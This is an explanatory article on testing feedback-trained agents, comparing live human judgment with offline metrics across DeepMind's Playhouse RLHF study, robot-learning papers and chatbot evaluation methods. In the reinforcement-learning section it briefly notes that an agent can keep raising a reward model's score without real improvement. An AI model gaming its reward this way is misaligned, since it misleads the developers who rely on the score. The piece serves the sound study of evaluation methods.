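# Testing feedback-trained agents with live human judges, and why offline metrics can disagree

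## Feedback-trained agents, live judgment and offline metrics

A feedback-trained agent is an AI system trained using people's judgments of its behaviour or that of similar agents. This training is meant to make the agent work better with people, and the most direct way to test whether it does is to have people use the agent and judge it. Because that takes many people and a lot of time, developers rely on offline metrics, which are scores they can get without anyone interacting with the agent during the test. These scores sometimes disagree with the judgments of people who use the agent.

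*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) explains why an agent that shares a simulated room with a person has no ready-made score. The person and the agent each control a figure that can walk about and pick things up. The paper uses the example of a small request, such as the person asking the agent to set a cup down nearby.

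A programmer might start with a rule that the agent succeeds if a cup is resting within one metre of the person when time runs out. This rule can give the wrong result if the cup is the wrong one, was there from the start, or is on the other side of a wall, or if the person wanders off while the agent is fetching it. The programmer can patch each of these cases, but the next person may type "pop that mug by me", or ask for a sofa nearby instead of a cup, and a metre means something different for a sofa. A good score has to work for all the ways of wording and fulfilling the request, and it shouldn't depend on things that don't matter, such as the cup's colour. Google DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) has a similar example about putting a ball close to a box. Putting the ball inside the box gets it as close as possible, but that's probably not what the speaker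 wants.

Sometimes a person giving an instruction has one object in mind but would accept another. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), by DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group, describes an episode in which one human player asked another to lift the object next to a magenta table, presumably meaning a red toy aeroplane. The second player instead lifted a blue keyboard by the same table. The researchers counted the episode as a success, which seems right given what the first player typed. A program that checked only whether the aeroplane had been lifted would have scored it as a failure.

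The same researchers wrote programmed checks for a few very plain requests, such as picking up a named object, and argued only that no program can check success in general. But even plain requests require arbitrary decisions. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, a 2022 paper by the Interactive Agents Team, points out that a check for "lift" must specify how high the object has to go, and whether that height depends on the object. For questions, someone has to anticipate that "blue", "light blue", "cyan" and "sky blue" may all be correct answers about the same toy. A large neural network might handle the cup, the sofa and the sky-blue toy quite well, but somebody would then have to check its judgments against people's.

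### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent here is a program that receives observations and produces actions. In the simulated room, it observes images and typed text, and it acts by moving, grabbing and typing words. The agent's *policy* assigns a probability to each action it could take next, given everything it has observed so far. This probability is usually written π(aₜ | o₀, …, oₜ), where aₜ is the action at time t and o₀, …, oₜ are the observations up to then. An *episode* is one session, from a fresh start to a stop.

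Imitation learning trains a policy on recordings of people. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the developer adjusts the policy to give high probability to the actions people took, by minimising the sum of −ln π(aₜ | o₀, …, oₜ) over the recorded actions. The agent does not act during training. The resulting imitation-trained agent is the usual baseline for judging what feedback added.

In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and receives a number, the reward, for how things went. Training makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. In Go or StarCraft, the rules of the game supply the reward. Nobody can write down a reward for the cup task, so developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict human judgments and use its output as the reward. In DeepMind's case, the judgments were marks that people placed on recordings wherever the agent made progress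 or slipped back.

Agents generally learn by imitation first because an untrained agent moves more or less at random and rarely succeeds. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* gives the example of an agent that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. A person would have to watch roughly 1,000 attempts before seeing a success to reward, and nearly all the feedback until then would be negative. An agent that already imitates people succeeds often enough for the judgments to be informative. The comparison that matters later is therefore usually between an imitation-trained agent and a copy that also learned from feedback. Both are already fairly capable, and the comparison measures how much the feedback added.

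### The Playhouse

Much of the evidence on live judgment comes from one environment, the Playhouse, a simulated 3D house that DeepMind built on a commercial game engine. The Interactive Agents Team introduced it in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) as a larger successor to the previous year's Playroom. It has rooms such as a living room, a pantry and a bathroom, filled with furniture, toys and household objects, and the software randomly rearranges everything for each episode. Two players each control an avatar that can move, grasp and carry things, and they talk by typed chat.

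The *setter* gives instructions or asks questions, and the *solver* carries them out or answers. When DeepMind recorded people playing together, the setter often received a loose prompt from the researchers, then looked around the house and turned it into a specific request. For example, a setter prompted to ask whether some object exists might ask whether there is a blue duck in a room without furniture. In other episodes, setters could make up their own requests within broad limits. One told the solver to pick any object and use it to knock a tennis ball off a stool so that the ball rolled near the clock.

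The resulting 2021 dataset is varied, with 778,808 distinct setter instructions. It has 275,676 training episodes and 34,399 test episodes of five minutes each, or nearly three years of play. An average episode has about four instructions, and each takes the setter and solver about 39 seconds to complete.

In a live evaluation, a person plays the setter and the agent plays the solver. In the 2022 feedback study, the sessions again lasted five minutes, and after each interaction the setter reported whether it had succeeded, yes or no. This is about as close as a controlled experiment comes to measuring what developers care about, but it has limitations. The Playhouse is much simpler than a real house. The setters in the 2021 evaluation were also cooperative. They made the kinds of request they would have made of another person and did not try to make the agent fail, so a Playhouse success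 rate measures how often the agent succeeds with cooperative users.

The Playhouse is still in use. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a much more capable Google DeepMind agent, built on the company's Gemini model and trained there and in a range of video games. Part of its training data came from pairs of human setters and solvers.

### Two questions to ask of any measurement

"Human evaluation" can mean that a person used the agent or that a person watched a video of it, which are quite different tests. It helps to distinguish tests by whether a person interacts with the agent during the test and by who or what gives the verdict. The verdict can come from a program, a model, a *rater* (someone who judges a recording without having interacted with the agent) or an *evaluator* (someone who interacts with the agent and then judges it).

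The distinction goes back further in research on language models. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) sorted metrics by whether they cover only the final output or the whole process, whether they take the user's perspective or a third party's, and whether they measure quality or something more personal, such as enjoyment. They pointed out that standard benchmarks use only one of the eight possible combinations, the quality of the final output as judged by a third party.

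Here is how live evaluation and the five offline metrics come out on the two questions.

| Measurement | What happens in the test | Does a person interact with the agent? | Who or what gives the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live evaluation | A person instructs the agent and responds to it in real time | Yes | Usually the evaluator; sometimes raters or a program |
| Action-prediction score | The agent receives observations from a held-out recording and assigns probabilities to what the person did next | No | A program |
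| Scripted task | A program issues an instruction and the agent acts on it | No | A program |
| Replay test | Software replays a recorded human interaction up to a chosen moment, then the agent takes over | No | Raters, in the Playhouse version |
| Simulated user | A model plays the person's part | No | A program, a model or raters |
| Learned judge | A model scores a recording of the agent | No | A model |

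Real evaluations don't always fit neatly into one row. A learned judge can also score recordings of live sessions, replacing the evaluator's verdict but not the evaluator's part in the conversation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a simulated user may both produce the user's side of the conversation and rate the agent afterwards. A model could do one of these jobs convincingly and the other poorly.

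Live sessions don't always end with the evaluator's verdict either. In the 2020 Playroom study, people played with the agents in real time, but raters judged the agents later from recordings. Zhou and colleagues ran a more recent experiment using τ-bench, which tests how an agent handles customer-service requests for an airline or a shop. Normally, a model plays the customer and a program scores the agent. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the program passes the agent if the final state of the company's database exactly matches the one correct outcome and the agent's replies contain the required information. Zhou and colleagues replaced the simulated customer with 451 real people across 165 tasks, kept the agent and the scoring program, and added a survey. They could then compare the program's verdict on each conversation with the verdict of the person who took part in it.

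It also matters which human gives the verdict. The evaluator knows which cup she meant and whether the wait was irritating. Someone rating a recording has to guess at both, but can rewind, and several raters can judge the same recording. The SIMA team used five raters per video because raters did not always agree. It used them only for tasks where it could not easily write an automatic check. For other tasks, it used programs that read the environment's internal state or the text on the game's screen. All of these tests, including the human ratings, count as offline because nobody was playing with the agent at the time.

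### Why developers use both kinds

Live evaluation measures the goal itself, or something very close to it. The person interacting with the agent can change the request halfway through, answer the agent's question, get in its way or lose patience. A recording can't respond to what the agent does, and a scripted task includes only what its programmer thought of.

The drawback of live evaluation is the human time it takes. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that live evaluation in the Playhouse took about 2,200 five-minute episodes per agent on average. That is roughly 183 hours, and none of it can go faster than real time. The team went on to evaluate more than 500 agents with its replay test. Evaluating 500 agents live would have taken over 90,000 hours. One of the team's best agents could not be tested live at all because it was too large to run in real time.

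Live results are also hard to repeat, because two setters will ask for different things, and the same setter may ask for different things a week later. Offline tests can start every agent from the same position as many times as the developer likes. Action-prediction scores and scripted tasks use few enough resources to run automatically during training, when a developer most needs to know that something has gone wrong. A scripted task can also isolate one skill, such as counting, whereas the cause of a failure in a live session may be unclear.

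Companies that sell agents divide the work in much the same way. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends automated tests on every change to an agent, with periodic human review to calibrate them, and warns that automated tests can create false confidence when they don't match how people use the product. It also recommends A/B tests, which give different versions of an agent to different groups of real users and compare outcomes such as whether the users finish their tasks. On the two questions above, an A/B test is live, and its verdict usually comes from a program. It takes days or weeks and covers only versions the company was willing to release.

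In one of Anthropic's examples, its model Claude Opus 4.5 was working on a flight-booking task from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The model found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the user a better result than the test's designers had planned for, but the scoring program marked the attempt as a failure.

A developer who has trained an agent on feedback needs to know whether the training improved the agent for the people who use it, and whether an offline metric could have detected the improvement. The first question requires a live comparison of the agent before and after training, under conditions similar enough that the feedback is the likely cause of any difference. The second requires testing a range of good and bad agents both live and offline to see whether the scores correlate. A single correct call is weak evidence for an offline metric, because a metric that carried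 no information would still pick the better of two agents half the time.

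## Training an agent on human feedback and testing it with people

In 2022, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team took an imitation-trained Playhouse agent, trained a copy of it further on people's judgments, and had people interact with both. The study, *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is a good starting point because it covers the whole process, from collecting raters' feedback to having the people who give the agent tasks judge it live. Robotics researchers have since changed most of the training method.

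### From imitation to marked episodes

The imitation-trained agent had 71 million parameters. It learned by behavioural cloning from recordings of pairs of people, and was also trained to tell whether an image and a line of text came from the same recording. People then took the setter role and played with this agent, using the same kind of loose prompts as before, such as asking for three or more objects in a row. A modifier could add a constraint, such as avoiding the words "bed", "door" and "window".

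In some sessions, a second person watched from the agent's viewpoint. When the agent was clearly failing, this person took over its avatar, finished the task and handed control back. So the recordings contained many of the agent's mistakes immediately followed by human corrections.

Raters then watched recordings from the solver's viewpoint. They could move back and forth through the video and click on any moment when the solver made progress or slipped back. In their instructions, the example task was to put an orange duck on a shelf in the bedroom. Picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf should each get a positive mark, while picking up something else, entering the wrong room or knocking things over should get a negative one. Raters also marked what the solver typed, negatively for a wrong answer and positively for a relevant question, such as which of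 two balls the setter meant.

The raters placed 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode, covering roughly 30,000 hours of play. Some episodes showed two people playing together, which gave the raters long stretches of good behaviour to mark. Most episodes had only one rater, so the dataset covers many situations but contains little information about how often raters agree.

### Why the raters compared moments and not episodes

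Many earlier feedback methods showed people two outputs and asked which was better. This is easy to arrange for text, because a language model can summarise the same article twice and a reader can compare the summaries. Two Playhouse episodes are hard to compare because they usually differ in the layout of the house, the conversation and the tasks. A rater's choice might depend mostly on which setter had asked for something easier.

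The researchers considered resetting the house and asking a setter to repeat the same interaction, but long interactions diverge even from identical starts, and a method that depends on exact resets would be hard to use with real robots. Asking raters to score behaviour on a numerical scale requires an arbitrary choice of scale.

Two moments in the same episode share a house, a setter and usually a request. If a rater places a mark between them, the researchers infer that the rater prefers the later moment if the mark is positive and the earlier one if it is negative.

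The paper discusses a weakness of this approach. Raters tend to judge what is happening right now, and the method counts every mark equally. If a setter asks for a tin at the back of a crowded shelf, the solver may have to knock a few things off to reach it, but the raters' instructions list knocking things over as a mistake. An agent trained on such marks could become reluctant to take a step that looks bad but is necessary to finish the task.

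### The Inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model

The reward model turns these preferences into numbers. It builds on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. In that model, each option has a utility U, and the probability that a person prefers A to B is σ(U(A) − U(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two options have equal utility, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The team called its version "inter-temporal" because A and B are two points in time.

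Let xₜ stand for all the images and dialogue from the start of an episode up to time t. The reward model is a neural network that takes xₜ and outputs one number, the utility U(xₜ). For training, the software picks two moments from an episode and computes the utility u₁ at the earlier one and u₂ at the later one. The loss, which training tries to make small, depends on the marks in between:

| Marks between the two moments | Loss for the pair |
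|---|---|
| Positive only | −ln σ(u₂ − u₁) |
| Negative only | −ln σ(u₁ − u₂) |
| None | C × (u₂ − u₁)² |
| Both kinds | None; training skips the pair |

Here ln is the natural logarithm and C is a constant that sets how strongly the utility should stay flat when nobody marked anything. (These signs follow the pseudocode in the paper's appendix. The equation in the main text lacks the minus sign.)

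Once the reward model is trained, the agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

rₜ = U(xₜ₊₁) − U(xₜ)

Here is an example with invented utilities, using the request about the orange duck and treating each event as a single step.

| Event | Utility afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The setter makes the request | 0.2 | |
| The agent picks up the duck | 1.2 | +1.0 |
| It drops the duck in the corridor | 0.7 | −0.5 |
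| It picks the duck up again | 1.2 | +0.5 |
| It puts the duck on the bedroom shelf | 2.4 | +1.2 |

Suppose a rater marked the first pick-up as positive. The loss for the pair of moments just before and after it is −ln σ(1.0), or about 0.31. If the network had swapped the two utilities, the loss would be −ln σ(−1.0), or about 1.31, and training would push them towards the right order. If the rater marked the drop as negative, the loss for the moments just before and after it is −ln σ(0.5), or about 0.47. Training would skip a pair that ran from the request to just after the drop, because that span contains both a positive and a negative mark.

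The rewards add up to 2.2, which is the final utility minus the initial one. The rewards for dropping the duck and picking it up again nearly cancel out, so the agent can't collect much reward by repeating these actions. The cancellation isn't exact because the training discounts later rewards, multiplying them by 0.96 for each step of delay.

The team started the reward model from the weights of the imitation-trained agent and kept training it to imitate people alongside the new loss. To create examples of mistakes, they replaced the instruction or the solver's reply in about a third of the episodes with one from a different episode, so that the behaviour no longer matched the request. In one of the paper's examples, a setter asks for a row of yellow fruit. The reward rises when the agent picks up a yellow fruit and falls when it picks up a red one, at about the same moments that raters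 marked. The researchers also tried a network that directly predicted where raters would click. An agent trained with this network did better than the imitation-trained agent but significantly worse than one trained with the Inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model.

### Reinforcement learning with a replayed setter

Reinforcement learning needs too many episodes for live setters to take part in all of them. Instead, the software rebuilt the house from a recorded episode and replayed the human setter's movements and messages while the agent acted freely. (In a side experiment, a model trained to imitate setters gave the instructions.) A replayed setter can't react, so the agent had little chance to learn two-way interaction.

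The new agent began as a copy of the imitation-trained one. It then learned simultaneously from the reward rₜ for its actions in the replayed episodes and the behavioural cloning loss on recordings of people.

The average reward per episode rose steadily during training and was similar on episodes that the team had held out, so the agent had learned something more general than how to score well on particular recordings. These results don't show that people would find the agent better, because the same reward model produced both the training signal and the score. If the reward model had learned to reward something that people don't care about, reward on the held-out episodes would still have risen. An agent can also keep raising a reward model's score after people stop seeing any improvement.

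### What live setters reported

In the live test, setters gave an average of 3.5 instructions or questions per episode and judged the feedback-trained agent successful 89% of the time. The paper describes this as 93% of the human level in one place and 92% in another, possibly because of rounding. These figures imply that human solvers succeeded in about 96% or 97% of interactions.

The imitation-trained agent did significantly worse, but the paper shows its score only as a bar on a chart, without a number. The closest printed figure is from the team's 2021 paper, *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, in which an earlier version of the agent succeeded in over 70% of interactions, which was 75% of the human level. Compared with the 89% success rate, this would mean failures fell from nearly 30% to 11%. The comparison is rough because the 2021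 test was separate and the 2021 agent was smaller, with 57 million parameters.

The feedback-trained agent also completed tasks faster than the imitation-trained one, particularly when following instructions. The researchers timed each interaction from the setter's request until the setter judged the task complete. Google DeepMind explains that imitation treats every moment of an interaction as equally important. The players in the 2021 recordings were idle a lot of the time, so an agent that copies them will probably copy some of the waiting. Reinforcement learning with discounted rewards favours making the next bit of progress quickly.

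The gains were much larger for movement than for answering questions. The paper doesn't establish why, but the training settings may have contributed. The weight on reinforcement learning was half the weight on imitation for movement, but only one fiftieth for language. The losses may differ in size, so these ratios can't be compared exactly, but they suggest that the agent's language stayed closer to imitation. The raters' marks may also help less with short answers, which have few intermediate steps to reward.

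### How independent the evidence is

The setters' verdicts are the best evidence in the study that the feedback helped, because none of them were used in training and they came from the people who had made the requests. The reward model, by contrast, was trained on judgments from people watching recordings. However, the live test used the same simulated house as the training, so it is weak evidence of how well the agent would do elsewhere.

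Longer training alone doesn't seem to explain the feedback-trained agent's improvement. On a scripted task of putting one object next to another, the imitation-trained agent stopped improving after about 700,000 updates, and adding reinforcement learning at that point roughly doubled the success rate. Model size doesn't seem to explain the improvement either. The feedback-trained agent outscored an imitation-trained agent more than twice its size (165 million parameters) on both the scripted tasks and the replay test.

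This agent's reward did not include the scripted checks. A different agent, which did train on those checks, scored poorly on people's own requests. In the replay test, people, rather than the reward model, judged recordings of the agents continuing 162 human-made scenarios. But the feedback-trained agent had also practised with replayed setters, so some of its advantage in this test could come from being used to a partner who never reacts, a problem that only the live test avoids.

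### Two rounds of tower building

The team also tested whether feedback on the improved agent could improve it again, using only tower-building tasks. Setters first asked the imitation-trained agent for towers in 55,000 episodes, choosing for themselves which objects to use and where. Raters marked the recordings, and the team used the marks to train a reward model and a new agent. Setters then played another 66,000 episodes with the new agent, and the team added the marks from those episodes to the earlier data and trained again.

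According to Google DeepMind, the imitation-trained agent had a success rate of 0.28. The first round of training on human feedback raised this to 0.57 and the second to 0.72, compared with 0.61 for human players.

A second round is useful because a reward model is only reliable for behaviour similar to what the raters have seen. An agent that has learned to build half a tower will make mistakes that the first agent never got far enough to make. The result is limited to one movement task, and the scores come from a replay test made specially for that task. No setter talked to the agent during the test, so "better than humans" here means better at carrying out a recorded request for a tower. The result also took 121,000 episodes, or about 10,000 hours of people playing.

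### Robots trained on outcomes and corrections

Later projects have often required less work from the people giving feedback. In *SIMA 2*, one Gemini model proposes tasks in a virtual world and another scores the agent's attempts, so the agent can practise without a person marking its progress. Robot developers still use human judgments, but many now ask people only whether an attempt succeeded, and let an operator step in when the robot goes wrong.

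In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a robot at the company Physical Intelligence with two kinds of human feedback. The robot runs on a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. It first learned from demonstrations, then attempted tasks such as folding laundry. People labelled each attempt as a success or a failure, and during some attempts an expert took over by remote control to correct a mistake.

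A second network, the value function, learned from these labels to estimate how far the robot was from finishing. The robot loses 1 point for each step and many more for a failure, so on a successful attempt the value is roughly minus the number of steps remaining. Say the value is −100 before a movement that takes 10 steps and −80 after it. The movement lost 10 points but raised the value by 20, so its *advantage* is +10. The developers labeled each movement "positive" or "negative" depending on whether its advantage passed a threshold. The robot learned from both kinds, and the developers then ran it with the label set to "positive".

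This method and the Playhouse method both reward changes in a learned estimate of how well the agent is doing. Playhouse raters had to find the important moments themselves, whereas here one label covers an attempt that may last several minutes, and the value function has to learn which moments mattered. The method always labels human corrections "positive", which assumes that the expert's corrections were good. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even experts are inconsistent, and that corrections do little for finer points such as speed.

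Training on the robot's own attempts and the corrections more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on making espresso and folding varied laundry, compared with a model that had already learned from demonstrations of the task. Success rates reached 90% or more on every task except the varied laundry. In a separate experiment without corrections, the robot learned to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing up 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts each, starting from a position where the earlier model had often failed.

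The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. These runs are good evidence that it could keep working outside a short test. The success rates came from raters who judged each attempt on several measures of quality. These ratings are fairly close to the training signal, which was also a human judgment of success, but they covered new attempts and came from people rather than from the value function. A rater's opinion of a folded shirt is probably close to the owner's.

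Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained a single model on 16 two-armed robots at once. The robots worked on eight tasks, from restocking grocery shelves to brewing tea and mixing cocktails. They sent their attempts to a central computer, which updated the model and sent it back to all of them. Operators could step in when a robot needed correcting. Each method in the comparison had four hours, or about 60 hours of robot time. These were the average scores:

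| Training method | All eight tasks | Four long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Imitation with human corrections (HG-DAgger) | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Reinforcement learning on stored data | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus learning during deployment | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The paper's abstract calls the 0.95 a success rate, which is accurate only for the grocery tasks. On the long tasks, trained evaluators used a rubric that gave each step 1 point if it went well, half a point for a small flaw or a single retry, and nothing for failure. A robot that needed one retry in a five-step task would score 0.9, but a mix of perfect attempts and attempts that left out the tea could also average 0.9. The improvement from 0.68 to 0.91 is large, but these scores don't show what share of people would have received a proper drink.

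Corrections by themselves helped much less on the long tasks. On the tea task, the robot trained with them scored 0.60, slightly below the 0.64 scored by the robot trained on demonstrations alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that human corrections vary too much and cover too few situations. Most of the benefit in their system seems to come from the robots' own successes and failures. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) goes further, with up to 96 robots learning without additional corrections from experts.

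Corrections can be more informative if the operator makes them earlier. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), the operator sees the movement a robot is about to make and can step in before it happens. Training then compares the robot's abandoned plan with what the operator did from the same position. Because the robot never has to carry out the worse option, this gives the matched comparison that the Playhouse team found hard to arrange. Robots trained this way made substantially fewer unnecessary recovery movements than robots trained on corrections made after a mistake.

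Someone watching can usually tell whether a robot has handled a shirt or a box well, but this is much harder when the robot is touching a person. *PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin et al., 2025) is about a robot arm for tasks such as washing someone in bed, where the arm may press on the person's stomach and shoulder at the same time. Easing the pressure in one place can increase it in another, so the robot needs to know which matters more to that person.

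The person gives feedback in ordinary words. If they say their stomach hurts a bit, the robot lowers the force it allows there and moves away to a safe position. It then tries different orderings of its priorities in a simulation of the same situation and resumes once it finds one that works. Madan and colleagues had already surveyed people about the kinds of contact they would accept, but they note that survey answers can differ from what people find comfortable when a robot is touching them.

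The team tested the method in simulation, then on a real robot arm, and finally with people in a realistic caregiving task. In the second test, the arm moved through a maze of upright cylinders, each representing a body part with its own comfort limit. Touch sensors can measure whether the arm stays within a cylinder's limit, but the people in the last test could also say how the contact felt. The researchers report that across these tests the robot adapted to individual preferences without doing its tasks any worse.

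## How a live evaluation session works and where it goes wrong

A live Playhouse session starts with the setter, who usually works from one of the researchers' prompts. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists 15 prompts for instructions, such as "Ask the other player to lift something", 10 prompts for questions, and 10 modifiers.

Suppose the setter is prompted to ask for one or more objects. She looks around, notices a toy boat on a shelf and types "bring me the boat". The agent tries to fetch it. When the setter thinks the agent has succeeded or cannot succeed, she records a yes or a no and makes another request. At about 3.5 requests per five-minute episode, each agent's roughly 2,200 episodes produce about 7,700 verdicts.

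The success rate is the number of yeses divided by the number of verdicts. An agent with 6,853 yeses out of 7,700 verdicts has a success rate of 89%. The team also plots the share of requests the agent has completed by each point in time. If an agent completes eight of ten requests, after 6, 9, 12, 15, 21, 28, 40 and 55 seconds, the curve reaches 40% at 15 seconds, 60% at 28 seconds and 80% at 55 seconds. It then stays flat because the agent never completes the other two.

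These times include any delay before the setter notices that the agent has finished. The results also depend on the setter's patience. A setter who gave up on every request after 30 seconds would record a success rate of 60% for the same agent.

### Agents that are too slow to test

A live session only works if the agent can keep up with the person. Real time in the Playhouse means 30 steps per second. The 2021 agent took in a new image only 3.75 times per second and chose eight successive movements from each one, which left it about 0.27 seconds to compute them. Larger networks need longer. According to *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, many of the team's agents ran at closer to half of real time. The agent that was too large to test live had 165 million parameters.

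This is a serious limitation, because larger agents scored better both live and on the replay test. The team chose to build the best agent it could, test it offline and work on its speed later. That makes sense for research, but it meant nobody knew how people would get on with the most capable agent.

If an agent is only a little too slow, the setter may give up before it finishes. At half speed, for example, a 20-second errand takes 40 seconds. Whether it is fair to penalize the agent for this depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who has to use the agent on the same computer will wait just as long, but a researcher who expects computers to get faster would rather know what the agent can do when given enough time.

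Delay can also limit robot evaluations. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) ran the networks that control their robot arms on remote servers. They found the extra delay negligible for handling objects that stay still, but expect that faster-moving tasks may need a computer on site.

### Who judges, when, and on what scale

Playhouse setters judged their sessions themselves, whereas in the 2020 Playroom study, raters judged the 27,895 recordings of live sessions. DeepMind didn't publish a comparison of setters' and raters' verdicts on the same sessions. Chatbot researchers have come closer to such a comparison, because chatbot sessions are much cheaper to run.

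*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared several ways of having crowdworkers judge four chatbots. In some versions, a worker and a bot took six turns each, and the worker marked every bot reply and then rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5. In another, two bots each offered a reply at every turn and the worker chose one, which became part of the conversation. Other workers read two finished conversations and chose the better speaker.

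The researchers expected one bot, a version of BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters, to beat the other three. These are its win rates when the question was which bot the worker would prefer for a long conversation (for the single-bot methods, the researchers calculated win rates from the scores):

| BlenderBot compared with | Choosing a reply each turn | Choosing between finished conversations | Marking each reply | Rating at the end |
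|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same bot with no minimum reply length | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| A much smaller version | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| A bot of the same size without dialogue training | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

No method was best for all three. The last row matters most for choosing between evaluators and raters. The bot without dialogue training often gave replies that made little sense in context, and Smith and colleagues suggest that this is obvious during a conversation but easier to miss when reading someone else's. The gap was even wider when they asked which bot sounded more human, at 93% for people choosing replies as they chatted and 54% for people reading finished conversations. This is some evidence for asking the person who took part, but it isn't conclusive because the two methods also differ in whether people judge single replies or whole conversations.

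I would be even more careful with the first row.

Smith and colleagues consider a method more sensitive if the expected winner wins more often, which assumes that the expected winner is better. Seeing two replies side by side makes their length more noticeable. If that leads people to favour the longer reply, the method will look sensitive here whether or not users prefer long replies.

The timing of a rating also matters. The workers' marks for later replies predicted their rating of the whole conversation better than their marks for earlier replies did, so they may have remembered the end best. Playhouse setters judge each request right after it ends, so they have little to remember. But judging requests one at a time may miss faults that only show over a whole session, such as an agent that keeps asking the same question.

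Developers can also evaluate a chatbot much later, after releasing it to the public, by measuring how long people talk to it and whether they come back. Unlike paid crowdworkers, these users have their own reasons for talking, but conversation length is only indirect evidence of quality.

Recent studies still mix these methods. In *From Generic Empathy to Personalized Emotional Support* (2025), 50 undergraduates talked to randomly assigned chatbots and rated them from 1 to 5, while four graduate students chose between two bots' replies at every turn. Choosing at every turn compares the bots closely, but the conversation mixes their replies, so neither bot has to continue from only what it said earlier. This method also wouldn't work in the Playhouse, where an agent can't carry the same cup to two places at once.

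Robotics researchers instead run the two systems one after the other. In RoboArena, an evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction and runs two control policies without knowing which is which, putting the objects back between runs. The evaluator then gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better one and explains the choice. Atreya and colleagues found that evaluators regularly gave both policies the same progress score but clearly preferred one, for example because it moved faster or more confidently, a difference that a yes-or-no verdict would have missed.

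Preferences show which of two systems is better, but not whether either is good. Researchers often convert them into Elo ratings, which come from chess. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test in which people compare spoken replies to recorded requests, starts every system at 1,000 points. The winner of an even match gains 2 points, and a favourite gains less for winning. A 400-point lead corresponds to winning about 91% of the time, even if both systems perform badly.

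*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case. On a humanoid robot, every policy tested had a success rate of zero on each of five tasks, which a ranking alone would have hidden. Average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%, so the policies differed, but all were far from completing the tasks.

### Easier requests for weaker agents

Letting people choose their own requests makes a test more like real use, but the results then depend partly on what they choose to ask. The Playhouse team noticed that setters subtly changed their instructions to suit the agent, giving somewhat easier ones to less competent agents. If an agent has just failed to find a boat, a setter may see little point in asking it to put three boats in a row.

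Here is an invented example in which the change is large enough to hide a real difference:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easy requests | 90% | 80% |
| Success on hard requests | 60% | 40% |
| Requests received | 400 easy, 600 hard | 800 easy, 200 hard |
| Successes | 360 + 360 = 720 | 640 + 80 = 720 |
| Measured success rate | 72% | 72% |
| Success rate on an even mix | 75% | 60% |

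Agent A is better at both kinds of request, but the two agents get the same score. A smaller imbalance would only narrow the gap. If A received an even mix and B received 60% easy requests, they would score 75% and 64%, a gap of 11 points instead of 15. This error makes agents look more alike than they are, so it is unlikely to explain why the feedback-trained agent beat the imitation-trained one. The true improvement may have been larger than the measured one.

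Easy requests can also hide a difference between agents when both receive the same mix. In the 2022 feedback study, the team trained one agent with replayed human setters and another with a model that imitated setters. The two did about equally well with live setters. On replay scenarios taken from sessions in which setters had tried to challenge the agent, the one trained with the imitation model did significantly worse. On an older, easier set of replay scenarios, the two again did about equally well. Replay alone doesn't explain the gap, since both sets used it. The live requests were probably too easy to show the difference.

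The simplest remedy is to give both agents the same request. RoboArena and RoboColosseum both do this. For RoboColosseum, Nguyen and colleagues ran 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories. Tasks varied between comparisons, but within each one the robot, instruction, objects, starting layout and time limit stayed the same.

Atreya and colleagues also adjust for difficulty statistically. Their model extends the Bradley-Terry model by sorting comparisons into hidden groups of tasks. The probability that an evaluator prefers policy A to policy B is

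p(A > B) = Σₜ νₜ · σ(θ_A + ψ_A,ₜ − τₜ) · (1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_B,ₜ − τₜ))

Here θ is a policy's overall ability, τₜ is the difficulty of task group t, ψ is how much better or worse than usual a policy does on that group, and νₜ is the share of comparisons in that group. Each product is roughly the chance that A manages the task and B doesn't. Suppose A has an ability of 1, B has an ability of 0, and there are no task-specific differences. The product is about 0.37 on a task of difficulty 0, about 0.02 on a very hard task (difficulty 5), and less than 0.01 on a very easy one (difficulty −5). Comparisons on tasks that both policies can do, or that neither can, carry little information about which is better.

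To check the rankings, the researchers ran all seven policies on every task, 4,284 attempts in total, and ranked them by average progress. The difficulty-adjusted ranking from 612 comparisons was closer to this reference than the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking. It was also closer than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks, although RoboArena had a slight advantage because only its comparisons used the same tasks as the reference ranking.

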